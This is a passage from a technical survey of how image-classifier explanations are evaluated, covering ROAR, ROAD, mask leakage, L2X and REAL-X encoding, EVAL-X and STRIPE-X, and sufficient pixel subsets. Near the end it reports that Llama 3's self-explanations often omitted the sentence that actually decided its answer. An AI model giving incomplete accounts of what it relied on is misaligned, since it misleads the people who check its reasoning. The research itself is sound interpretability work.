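ROAR also requires an attribution map for every training image, and ImageNet has 1.28 million of them. Zheng and colleagues tested two attribution methods on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version with 200 classes. This took 7,378 seconds with ROAR and 4,026 with F-Fidelity, and the gap grows with each additional method.

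### Whether a retrained model explains the original

Hooker and colleagues defend ROAR by arguing that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. This is plausible when the original model is accurate and the data has little redundancy. If accuracy stays high, the evidence about the original model is much weaker, because the remaining pixels are sufficient for some network of that architecture but perhaps not for the one that made the decision.

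Fine-tuning keeps the model closer to the original. Hesse and colleagues found that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 changed its confidence in the correct class by an average of 0.049, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the original and VGG-16, an unrelated network. The Grad-CAM maps of the original and fine-tuned models were also much more alike. But a second ResNet-50 trained from different random weights would have been a stricter comparison than VGG-16. Similar answers with at most one patch missing also don't guarantee similar answers with nearly all of them missing.

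Searching for small subsets requires much heavier masking during training, which makes the retrained model differ more from the original. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet with different maximum amounts of masking. When they used larger maximums, the network stayed over 60 per cent accurate on CIFAR-100 with half of each input masked, but its predictions matched the original network's less often. Training a network on inputs with 95 per cent of their pixels missing would probably change it more than the fine-tuning in either of these studies did.

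Balasubramanian and Feizi's comparison is more encouraging. Under layer masking, their standard network and the one trained with grey patches needed almost the same share of the image on average, but the two could still rely on different patches.

One way to avoid the problem is to train a model with masks before putting it into use and then explain that same model, so that the subset sizes describe the model people use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes this for text, on the grounds that retraining afterwards takes a lot of compute, leaks the label and measures a substitute for the true model. If a model already in use is retrained, the resulting subset size is better evidence of how much input is needed to predict the label than of how much the original model used.

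## When the shape of the mask gives away the class

Retraining causes a different problem when the masks depend on what each picture shows. The new model learns from both the values and the positions of the kept pixels, and the positions alone may identify the class, a problem called mask leakage. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found an extreme case in L2X, a method from 2018. Its selector network receives the whole image and chooses which pixels to keep, and its predictor network classifies the masked image. When L2X kept only one of the 784 pixels in each MNIST image, the predictor still recognised 96.0 per cent of the digits, compared with 97.8 per cent for a network that received the full image.

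The value of a single pixel can't distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had learned to recognise the digit and encode it in the position of the pixel it chose, and the predictor had learned to decode the digit from that position. The measured size of one pixel is far too small, because the decision depended on all the pixels the selector used to recognise the digit, which may have been most of the image.

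### Why a code needs only one feature

L2X and a similar method, INVASE, train the two networks together. Their shared objective is to maximise

average of [log q(y | masked input) − λ × R(number of features kept)]

Here q is the predictor's probability for the correct class y, and the penalty R grows with the number of kept features. L2X uses a fixed limit on that number instead of a penalty. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution keeps at most one feature of each input.

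The proof is a counting argument. The selector needs K different masks to signal which of K classes an input belongs to. With p features, one mask keeps nothing and p masks keep a single feature, so these p + 1 masks are enough whenever K is no larger than p. The selector can classify the input and use a different mask for each class, and the predictor can then look up the class from the mask without error. Keeping more features would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

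MNIST has 785 masks that select at most one pixel, and only ten digits to encode. Allowing a second pixel raises the number of masks to 307,721, which is plenty to encode both the digit and the selector's confidence. A further lemma uses this to extend the argument to inputs whose class is uncertain.

The proof assumes that masked features are filled with a value no real feature takes, so the predictor can always distinguish them from the features that were kept. It also describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. INVASE kept much the same pixels for every digit, apparently because it was poorly optimised. BASE-X, a jointly trained method that Jethani and colleagues built for comparison, kept few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7, so even an empty mask can encode the class.

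Joint training also tends to leave out features whose only role is to determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues call these control flow features. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. Heart images help predict whether the patient will die if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. A selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant image, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from the kind of image it receives. Troponin affects every prediction but never appears in the subset, so the measured size is at least one too small.

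They tested this on three synthetic datasets with 11 features, where the sign of the eleventh determines which of the others produce the label. L2X selected the eleventh feature 24 to 62 per cent of the time. INVASE selected it 38 to 47 per cent of the time, though at the optimum it would never do so.

### An evaluator trained on random masks

One way to detect a code is to test the selected features on a model that had no chance to learn it. Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X for this purpose, a classifier trained on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half, whatever the input. These masks contain no information about the class, so the best the classifier can do is learn the probability of each class given the kept values. ROAR retrains its networks on the same masks being tested, so they can learn the code.

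REAL-X uses the same idea to choose features. Its predictor learns only from random masks, while its selector learns which features help that predictor. An arbitrary code is useless to the selector because the predictor doesn't know it. On MNIST, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
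| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Answering "1", the most common digit in the test set, for every image would also give about 11.4 per cent accuracy. The pattern was similar for chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. L2X's own predictor reached 75.0 per cent accuracy with L2X's selections, but EVAL-X reached only 54.0 per cent with them, not far above guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08.

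REAL-X also selected the eleventh feature every time in the synthetic datasets. Its subsets contained more irrelevant features, up to 10.7 per cent compared with at most 3.1 per cent for INVASE, so they may be slightly too large. They can also be hard to interpret. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) shows that the 128-pixel subsets REAL-X selected on CIFAR-10 are scattered widely over the pictures.

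On MNIST, EVAL-X's random masks keep 392 pixels on average and almost always between 350 and 434. An image with one kept pixel is therefore out-of-distribution for EVAL-X too, so 11.4 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how much one pixel reveals, although the true figure must be far below 96. Subsets with five per cent of the pixels are also out-of-distribution. If EVAL-X does badly on them merely because they are unfamiliar, it will overestimate the necessary size.

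Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separate networks, one for every subset of the 11 synthetic features, and found that it underestimated performance only slightly. But with only 11 features and every mask equally likely, very small subsets occur in training. For images, one could also draw the share of kept pixels at random, so that training covers sparse masks.

### Separating the mask from the values

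Leakage also occurs when nobody trains a selector to produce it. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) used mutual information to analyse leakage in tests that retrain a network, such as ROAR. Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. I(A; B | M) is the same quantity when M is already known.

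Let Y be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked input. One can add up what x′ and M together reveal about the class in either order:

I(Y; x′, M) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; x′ | M)

I(Y; x′, M) = I(Y; x′) + I(Y; M | x′)

Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

I(Y; x′) = I(Y; x′ | M) + I(Y; M) − I(Y; M | x′)

The left-hand side is the outcome of the test because it limits how accurately a retrained network can classify the masked inputs. The feature information, I(Y; x′ | M), is what the kept values add once the mask is known. The mask information, I(Y; M), is what the mask reveals by itself. Rong and colleagues call I(Y; M | x′) the mitigator, which is what the mask would still add for someone who already had the masked input.

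If the fill is a recognisable colour, the masked input already shows where the mask is. The mask then adds no further information, so the mitigator is zero and all of the mask information counts towards the outcome.

For example, suppose an object appears on the left or right of a plain background, equally often, and the class is the side it is on. The class is worth one bit of information. If a test removes the object and fills the hole with grey, the background reveals nothing, but the position of the hole reveals the class:

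| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Identical to the background | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

With the grey fill, a retrained network can still classify every image correctly from the shape of the mask, so the object looks dispensable even though it was the only evidence of the class. In a test of kept features, the same leak has the opposite effect and can make uninformative pixels look sufficient. Rong and colleagues imagine an explanation that masks from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained network could again be right every time, whatever the kept pixels showed.

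Leakage raises accuracy in both tests. When a test keeps only the selected pixels, the higher accuracy makes them look sufficient, so sufficient subsets appear smaller than they are. When a test removes the selected pixels instead, they look unnecessary, and more of the picture has to be removed before accuracy falls.

Rong and colleagues measured the mask information on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, as black-and-white images. With masks from one of the eight attribution methods they tested, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 85 per cent for a network trained on full images. They also trained a small network to recognise which pixels had been filled with the average colour. It made almost no mistakes, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

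The pixel values could still have been useful. The pixels that matter for recognising a ship often trace its outline, so both the mask and the values at those positions can show a ship. Feature information includes only what the values add to the mask, so it can be zero even when the values alone would identify the ship. The experiment undermines the test by showing that a retrained network may not need the values, but the kept pixels may still be sufficient.

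### Making the mask hard to recognise

Rong and colleagues tried to increase the mitigator with a fill that is hard to tell from the original pixels. Their method, noisy linear imputation, is a form of interpolation. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

removed pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If some of a missing pixel's neighbours are missing too, the method has to solve the equations for all of them together. In a simplified, single-row version, where each missing pixel is the average of the pixels to its left and right, a gap of two pixels between the values 2 and 8 is filled with 4 and 6. The method then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

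They compared rankings of the eight attribution methods under two orders of removal, most important pixels first and least important first. If both orders test the same thing, they should produce similar rankings. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation:

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| The two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
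| The two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Leakage can explain why the two tests disagree when the average colour replaces the masked pixels. SmoothGrad, a version of integrated gradients, had the masks that revealed the most about the class. It ranked first among the four versions when the test kept the important pixels and last when the test removed them, as one would expect if its masks raised accuracy in both tests. With the new fill, it ranked first in both.

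Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now made little difference to the rankings. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

The improvement was less consistent on Food-101, a set of larger photographs of food. With retraining, the correlation between removal orders rose from −0.26 to 0.26, but without retraining, as in ROAD, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' scores were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. ROAD is also biased toward blurred attribution maps, as Song and colleagues found ROAR to be.

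The CIFAR-10 results also give a rough idea of how much leakage affects size. For the SmoothGrad ranking, Rong and colleagues report the accuracy of retrained networks when different shares of the top-ranked pixels remain. Drawing straight lines between their measurements gives the share of pixels needed to reach a given accuracy:

| Fill | Share needed for 75% accuracy | Share needed for 80% accuracy |
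|---|---|---|
| Average colour | Under 10% | About 25% |
| Noisy linear imputation | About 16% | About 32% |
| Generative network | About 30% | About 68% |

The networks needed more pixels when the fill was harder to recognise. Two other factors may explain some of the increase. The generative network left artefacts when most of the picture was missing, and hiding the mask makes it harder for a network to distinguish original pixels from filled ones. Under a second ranking, based on guided backpropagation, the average colour had an advantage only when a tenth of the pixels remained, though that is the part of the range that matters most for small subsets.

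The removal test shows the other effect of leakage. When the top tenth of pixels ranked by SmoothGrad was replaced with the average colour, retrained networks were right 74.9 per cent of the time. Replacing the top half gave 75.0 per cent, as if the additional pixels had not mattered. With noisy linear imputation, accuracy was lower, at 69.7 per cent for the top tenth and 67.5 per cent for the top half.

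### A hole in the shape of sunglasses

Networks can also use the shape of a mask without being retrained. Blacking out a pair of sunglasses in a photograph leaves a black shape with the same outline. Balasubramanian and Feizi designed an experiment to separate the effect of the outline from the effects of the missing content and the fill colour.

They took photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly and masked the relevant object along its outline. They then cut the mask into four pieces of 112 by 112 pixels and moved each piece to the opposite corner. The broken mask covers the same area but no longer has the object's outline. It also uncovers parts of the object, which should raise accuracy. But if the network had been using the outline, losing it should make the increase smaller.

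Breaking up object-shaped masks raised accuracy less with black and grey fills than with layer masking, which runs the network only on the kept region. On average, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with object-shaped masks and the highest with broken ones. The difference between the methods was especially large for sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive outlines. For some classes, such as T-shirts, breaking the mask could lower accuracy even though it revealed parts of the object.

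Balasubramanian and Feizi assume that the fill colour does equal harm whether or not the mask is broken, because the masked area is the same. But breaking the mask adds straight edges and corners, and ResNet-50 reacts strongly to these when the fill is black or grey. This could explain part of the average difference, though it explains less convincingly why the effect was concentrated in classes such as sunglasses.

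Even a ResNet-50 trained with grey patches seemed to use the outlines of sunglasses and megaliths. This makes sense because a network can learn to ignore grey rectangles from random patches while still learning the outline of sunglasses from ordinary photographs.

A search for sufficient subsets could therefore accept a face with the sunglasses removed as sufficient for "sunglasses". Someone who trusted this result would overestimate how much the network relies on the face. A rectangular mask would hide the sunglasses' outline, but it might also cover the nose and ears, and a rectangle may itself suggest a class such as "crate".

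### A definition of encoding

A mask that predicts the class isn't always a problem, as the example of the ship's outline shows. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that makes the distinction. An explanation method encodes if, for some subsets that it selects with positive probability,

p(class | kept values, and the method chose this subset) ≠ p(class | kept values)

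If the kept pixel values already identify the ship, knowing that the method chose those pixels adds no information about the class, so the explanation doesn't encode. L2X's single-pixel explanation does encode, because the choice of position reveals almost everything about the class while the pixel's value reveals little.

The definition covers three patterns that researchers had described only informally. In position-based encoding, the location of an irrelevant feature stands for the answer, as in L2X. In prediction-based encoding, the method selects a feature that happens to suggest the right answer. For example, it might infer from the words "not great" that a film review is negative, but then select "terrible", a stronger word that describes the reviewer's day. In marginal encoding, the method leaves out a control flow feature such as troponin.

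Puli and colleagues illustrate marginal encoding with three independent random bits, a, b and c. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. An explanation selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never selects c. Suppose it selects a, and a is 1. Someone who knows the selection rule can infer that c is 1, so the probability that the label is 1 is 0.9. Given only the value of a, that probability is 0.7, because c might be 0. At a threshold of 0.8, one feature therefore appears sufficient when two are needed.

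ROAR gives this explanation the best possible score. When c is 1 and the test removes a, the remaining bits b and c carry no information about the label. The score therefore suggests that the explanation includes everything relevant and that c is dispensable, even though c determined every selection.

A fixed network that follows the three-bit rule could also appear not to need c if the fill for c happened to equal c's true value.

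EVAL-X detects some but not all encoding. It scores an explanation by the average log probability of the correct label given the kept values, so scores closer to zero are better. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible score can't encode. To reach that score, the kept values must predict the label as well as the full input does, so the choice of subset can't add any information about the label. But if a size limit makes that score unattainable, an encoding explanation can score higher than one that doesn't encode. In the three-bit example with a limit of one feature, the encoding explanation scores −0.44, while always selecting feature a scores −0.61.

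Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for encoding and call the result STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (average information that the choice of subset adds about the label, given the kept values)

They set α to 20. In the three-bit example, the added information is about 0.10 nats, so the encoding explanation's score falls to about −2.5. An explanation that doesn't encode has no penalty, and with two equally common classes it can't score below −0.69, the score for guessing. A score below −0.69 is therefore a sign of encoding.

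The test used images made of four patches, two of which showed a dog or a cat. The colour of a third patch determined which of the two animals gave the label.

| Explanation | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| The colour patch and the relevant animal | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same animal patch | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the relevant animal | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position stands for the answer | −0.69 | −5.95 |

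EVAL-X scored the relevant animal alone above a fixed patch, although selecting only the animal conceals the role of colour. STRIPE-X reversed the order. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it selected only the relevant animal in every image. This is consistent with its perfect record on the eleventh feature in the earlier experiments, where it could select more than one feature. Random masks prevent a selector from using an arbitrary code, but a strict size limit can still make it omit a feature that the prediction depends on.

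STRIPE-X depends on several trained models, and errors in them can make its scores wrong. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which a badly estimated EVAL-X model gives a perfect score to features that are pure noise. If the estimated penalty is wrong, a large α also lowers the scores of explanations whose masks don't give away the class.

They also used STRIPE-X on explanations written by Llama 3, a language model from 2024. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, and its final sentence determined whether the reader should swap them. They prompted the model to predict the sentiment about the film and list every word it had relied on. In more than 70 per cent of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one applied. The explanations scored −2.78, well below the limit of −0.69. Counting the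 listed words would therefore have understated how much of the review was needed.

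## Can five per cent of an image be enough?

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) reported the best-known small subset sizes in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They found that image networks stay highly confident when shown only a few scattered pixels in which people can recognise almost nothing, and called this "overinterpretation".

They trained three kinds of convolutional network, ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. They then ran the Sufficient Input Subsets procedure with a confidence threshold of 0.99, setting masked pixels to zero, which after preprocessing was the average colour. The subsets averaged 2.4 per cent of the picture for ResNet20, 2.5 for ResNet18 and 2.2 for VGG16, or 22 to 26 of the 1,024 pixels. These averages exclude the 10 to 22 per cent of test pictures on which a network's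 confidence never reached 0.99.

For most other experiments they kept exactly 5 per cent of each picture, the 51 pixels that backward selection removed last. The networks classified these pictures about as accurately as full ones:

| Network | Full pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.2% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.3% | 94.8% | 10.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

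Four people who looked at 100 of the selected subsets were right 19 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With 30 per cent of the pixels they reached 40 per cent, and with half the pixels 68 per cent. People score about 94 per cent on full pictures.

For ImageNet, a full sweep of backward selection would have taken about four billion runs of Inception v3 per picture. Carter and colleagues used the gradient to estimate the effect of masking each pixel, and removed 100 pixels at a time. At a threshold of 0.9, the subsets averaged about 9 per cent of the picture. Class averages ranged from 1.1 per cent for bearskin hats to 40 per cent for English foxhounds. Bee-eaters had the second-largest subsets, at 28.4 per cent, which fits Balasubramanian and Feizi's finding that ResNet-50 mistakes masked bee-eaters for other birds.

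Percentages can make these results look more alike than they are. Nine per cent of Inception v3's input is about 8,000 pixels, nearly eight times as many as in a whole CIFAR-10 image.

The ImageNet subsets lay mostly along the edges of the pictures. The subset for a pizza covered the plate and the table, and the one for a traffic light covered the sky. Carter and colleagues concluded that the network relies too heavily on backgrounds. But the search method may be partly responsible, because the gradient-based search also tended to select edge pixels on CIFAR-10. With the ordinary procedure, ResNet20's pixels gathered along the bottom edge, apparently because many removals left the confidence unchanged and the software broke ties in a fixed order. When the researchers broke ties at random, the selected pixels were closer to the centre. All of these subsets are sufficient, but their location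 is weak evidence of which parts of an ordinary picture the network relies on.

### What the search selects for

Backward selection tries about 523,000 masked pictures to reduce a CIFAR-10 picture to 51 pixels. At each of its 973 steps, it keeps the masked picture that the model classifies with the highest confidence, so the remaining pixels are far from a typical 5 per cent of the picture.

A weighted sum shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose each of the 1,024 pixels adds a random amount to the score, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The total for the whole picture has a standard deviation of 32, but the 51 largest contributions average about 2.06 each and add up to about 105. A picture with no net evidence for the class therefore contains a 5 per cent subset that appears to support the class strongly. Real networks don't add up independent contributions,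 so the numbers are only an illustration.

Confidence was higher on the selected pixels than on the full pictures, by an average of 0.035 for ResNet20, 0.016 for ResNet18 and 0.012 for VGG16. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove that this can happen whenever a method picks features because they support the predicted class, since it can leave out the evidence against that class. In a similar example, they describe a hospital note recording that a patient "denies chest pain", where leaving out "denies" could raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55 to 80 per cent.

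Even a perfect classifier would show this effect, so the higher confidence alone doesn't show that the networks misread anything. But the search also tends to select masked pictures that one network happens to misread. Among half a million unfamiliar pictures, some will probably get high confidence because of accidents in the network's weights.

Training against adversarial perturbations didn't prevent this. Carter and colleagues tested a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, and it was just as confident on sparse subsets. That is not very surprising, because replacing a pixel with the average colour often changes it by much more than 8 levels.

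### Transfer to other networks

If a subset contains ordinary evidence for a class, other networks should be able to use it. One ResNet18 classified its own 5 per cent subsets with 94.8 per cent accuracy. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified 27.6 per cent of the same masked images correctly. A ResNet20 got 29.2 per cent and a VGG16 got 27.5 per cent.

These results are well above the 10 per cent for random pixels, so the subsets contain some evidence that several networks can use. But most subsets were sufficient only for the network that selected them. A statement such as "5 per cent of this picture is enough to recognise a ship" therefore needs to specify the network, and even the training run.

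Carter and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that predict the class, and that each network learns its own selection of them. The networks may instead have learned similar patterns from full pictures but react differently to pictures that are 95 per cent grey. The transfer test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the second network wasn't trained on masked pictures either.

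### Retraining on the selected pixels

Carter and colleagues considered the objection that the small subsets merely reflect overconfidence. To test it, they had one network select 5 per cent of the pixels in every training and test picture. They trained new networks on the masked training pictures, with the true labels, and tested them on the masked test pictures. Accuracy was 92.5 per cent for ResNet20, 95.0 for ResNet18 and 92.6 for VGG16. Networks trained and tested on random 5 per cent subsets reached only 50 to 54 per cent. Carter and colleagues concluded that the selected pixels contain a real statistical signal.

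The kept pixels must carry some signal, because accidents that varied unpredictably from picture to picture would not help a new network classify test pictures. But the signal may come from the selection itself. The first network received each test picture in full, and the search kept the pixels that best supported its prediction. A new network could learn to infer that prediction from the positions of the kept pixels, which is called mask leakage. The positions of 51 pixels among 1,024 can encode about 290 bits, far more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten classes.

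To guard against leakage, the researchers selected pixels that supported the predicted class, not the true one. This keeps the mask from revealing the true class of a picture that the first network got wrong, but the mask can still reveal the prediction, which is right more than 92 per cent of the time.

Their own supplementary results suggest that this is what happened. They also trained new networks on pixels that a different kind of network had selected:

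| Network that selected the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels, rather than which network learned from them. ResNet20 reached 94.9 per cent with the 51 pixels that ResNet18 had selected, but only 92.2 per cent when trained and tested on full pictures. Fifty-one pixels can't contain more information than the whole picture, so the improvement must come from how ResNet18 selected them. On test pictures corrupted with noise, blur or snow, ResNet20 reached 70.0 per cent with full pictures and 75.1 per cent with ResNet18's pixels, again matching ResNet18 (75.2 per cent).

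The ImageNet results support the same conclusion. Carter and colleagues trained new Inception v3 networks on either a selected or a random tenth of each image, and recorded how often the correct class ranked first (top-1) or among the first five (top-5). The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of top-1 errors for which the correct class was still in the top five.

| Training and test pictures | Top-1 | Top-5 | Errors with the correct class in the top five |
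|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.2% | 93.5% | 72% |
| Selected 10% | 71.4% | 83.7% | 43% |
| Random 10% | 64.5% | 85.4% | 59% |

Selected pixels gave higher top-1 accuracy than random ones but lower top-5 accuracy. This makes sense if the selected pixels mainly convey the first network's answer, because they then help little when that answer is wrong. Random pixels preserve ordinary evidence, which often keeps the correct class near the top. For ResNet50, selected pixels gave slightly higher top-5 accuracy too, but their share in the last column was again lower, at 43 per cent compared with 53 per cent for random pixels.

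None of this shows whether the new networks use the positions of the pixels or their colours. Selection can leak a prediction through colours as well, for instance if the search keeps the few blue pixels in a picture because they support "ship". Training a network on the masks alone would help separate the two, but no published study seems to have done so for these subsets. The nearest evidence comes from Rong and colleagues, whose network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 using only an attribution method's masks. Backward selection leaves pixels that are more scattered, so its masks could be harder to classify.

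When Carter and colleagues randomly shifted and mirrored the masked training pictures, accuracy fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points. It should have fallen further if the networks relied on a code based on exact positions, like the single pixel of L2X, though outlines and local arrangements would survive these changes. When tested on full, unmasked pictures after this training, networks trained on selected pixels were right 11 to 14 per cent of the time, compared with 21 to 37 per cent for those trained on random pixels.

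The researchers rightly point out that full pictures are out-of-distribution for such networks. But that applies to both groups, so the networks trained on selected pixels had probably learned less about the objects themselves. The evidence is mixed, because VGG16 did better after training on selected pixels (42 per cent against 26) when the training images weren't shifted or mirrored.

Running the selected subsets through the networks trained on random subsets would also help. Those networks have learned to classify pictures that are 95 per cent grey, but random selection gave them no code to learn, so their accuracy would show how much the selected pixels reveal by themselves. Until someone runs this test, the 50 to 54 per cent accuracy on random subsets is a better guide than 92.5 per cent to how much 51 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture normally reveal.

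### Ensembles, input dropout and calibration

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. Carter and colleagues built some ensembles from five networks of the same kind and one from all 15 of their networks. The ensembles were more accurate than single networks and had larger sufficient subsets at every threshold, though the paper reports the sizes only in a graph. They suggest the subsets are larger because the networks in an ensemble rely on different evidence, so a subset has to contain enough evidence for several of them at once.

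That seems right and fits the selection effect. Averaging five networks reduces the influence of accidents in any one network's weights, so the search has fewer misreadings to exploit. If so, the subsets found for single networks understate how much evidence networks of this kind use.

Input dropout, which sets random pixels to zero during training, also made the subsets larger. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a network trained with grey patches needed less of the picture, but they removed patches at random. If a network hasn't been trained on the fill, it can misread it in ways that make a random subset less likely to be sufficient but give a careful search more ways to find a small subset that is. Training on masked pictures could therefore make random subsets smaller and searched subsets larger.

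Overconfidence also affects the size. Carter and colleagues recalibrated one network of each kind with temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by a constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. The average subset grew from 2.4 to 2.9 per cent of the picture for ResNet20, from 2.5 to 3.5 for ResNet18 and from 2.2 to 8.3 for VGG16. They call the increase slight, which is fair only for the ResNets. The VGG16 average is unreliable because only 23 test pictures still reached a confidence of 0.99, down from 9,048. The recalibrated networks make the same predictions as before, so the same confidence threshold can mean quite different things for different networks.

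### Minimal pixel sets across models

More recent comparisons include larger networks. In their 2025 study of 15 ImageNet networks, Kelly and colleagues ran ReX on 1,000 pictures and measured accuracy on the 500 that had labels:

| Family (three networks each) | Average set size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
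| ResNet152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

In the newer study, the more accurate model families tend to need fewer pixels, whereas Carter and colleagues found larger subsets in more accurate models. Kawano and colleagues' results agree with the newer study, since they found more separate sufficient subsets per picture in more accurate ImageNet networks, which leaves fewer pixels for each subset.

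Training may explain part of this. EVA and ConvNeXt V2 were first trained to predict the content of masked patches, so heavily masked images are less unfamiliar to them. The search method may also matter. ReX and the method of Kawano and colleagues start with whole regions, so they are probably less likely to find subsets that work only because the network misreads scattered pixels, and the network's reaction to the fill would mostly make their subsets larger. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

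Different networks also selected different pixels. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets as twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sizes, so identical sets score 1. Among the best networks of each family, the average overlap ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. The lowest value was for EVA Giant and Inception V4, whose sets differ so much in size that even complete overlap would score only about 0.38. Random placement would give about 0.08. The sets therefore overlap more than chance would predict, but not by much. The study doesn't repeat the transfer experiment, because it doesn't test whether one network can classify another's pixel sets.

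For Inception v3, the average sufficient subset was 23.9 per cent of the image in Kelly and colleagues' study and about 9 per cent in Carter and colleagues'. The smaller figure is surprising because Carter and colleagues set a stricter requirement, a confidence of 0.9, while Kelly and colleagues required only that the top class stay the same. Both filled masked pixels with zero after preprocessing. Carter and colleagues included only images that the network classified confidently, which probably explains some of the gap. Their search could also pick pixels from anywhere in the image.

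In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show how much the method used to rank pixels can change the measured size of a sufficient subset when everything else stays the same. They ranked pixels with ReX, LIME or Grad-CAM, then added them in that order to a zero-filled image until the network predicted the original class again. Averaged over three networks and three datasets, ReX needed about 4 per cent of the image and LIME about 14 per cent. Grad-CAM needed about 5 per cent on ResNet50 but 61 per cent on Swin-T, a vision transformer. All of these subsets are sufficient, so the larger ones overstate the minimum.

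The studies also disagree about misclassified pictures. Carter and colleagues found that these had smaller subsets than correctly classified pictures, but Kelly and colleagues found that they had larger ones, by an average of 2.6 per cent of the picture. This may be because Carter and colleagues' threshold admits only confident mistakes, while Kelly and colleagues also include uncertain predictions, where another class scores nearly as high and more pixels may be needed to outweigh it. Subset size is therefore not yet a reliable sign of an error.

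Small sets can also be fragile. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet50 to predict "ladybug", but adding no more than 20 further pixels from the same photograph changed the prediction to a newt. In another, the network gave "washbasin" a confidence of 0.6 on the full picture but only 0.04 on the sufficient subset, which was still the highest score among the 1,000 classes.

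*What Pixels Are Enough?* is a 2026 study that sets a different requirement.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* looks for pixels that preserve a chosen internal representation of the network instead of its decision. Compact regions were again sufficient across several architectures, but different representations depended on different pixels. The method can keep a pixel partially, so the number of pixels counted as kept depends on a cut-off.

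Kelly and Chockler also looked for sets that reproduce the network's original confidence and change the predicted class when removed. These sets covered 53 per cent of the picture on average with ReX, 54 per cent with LIME and 59 per cent with Grad-CAM. The three rankings gave sets of very different sizes when only the class had to stay the same, but of similar sizes under this stricter requirement. For the washbasin, the set covered 82 per cent.

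## One fill, sampled fills or every possible fill

In Kelly and Chockler's ladybug example, a few pixels were enough while the rest of the photograph was zero, but not after up to 20 more of its pixels returned. The decision held for one fill and failed for another. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), Bassan, Eliav and Gur distinguish three standards of sufficiency, according to which fills the decision has to survive:

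- One fill: the class stays the same when the removed features take one stated set of values.
- Sampled fills: the class stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ when the removed features take random values from a stated distribution.
- Every fill: the class stays the same for every set of values in a stated domain, which may include all possible values or only those within a distance ε of the original ones.

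Carter and colleagues' procedure and ReX use one fill. Random draws from an inpainter are a form of sampled fills.

### The four-feature example with random fills

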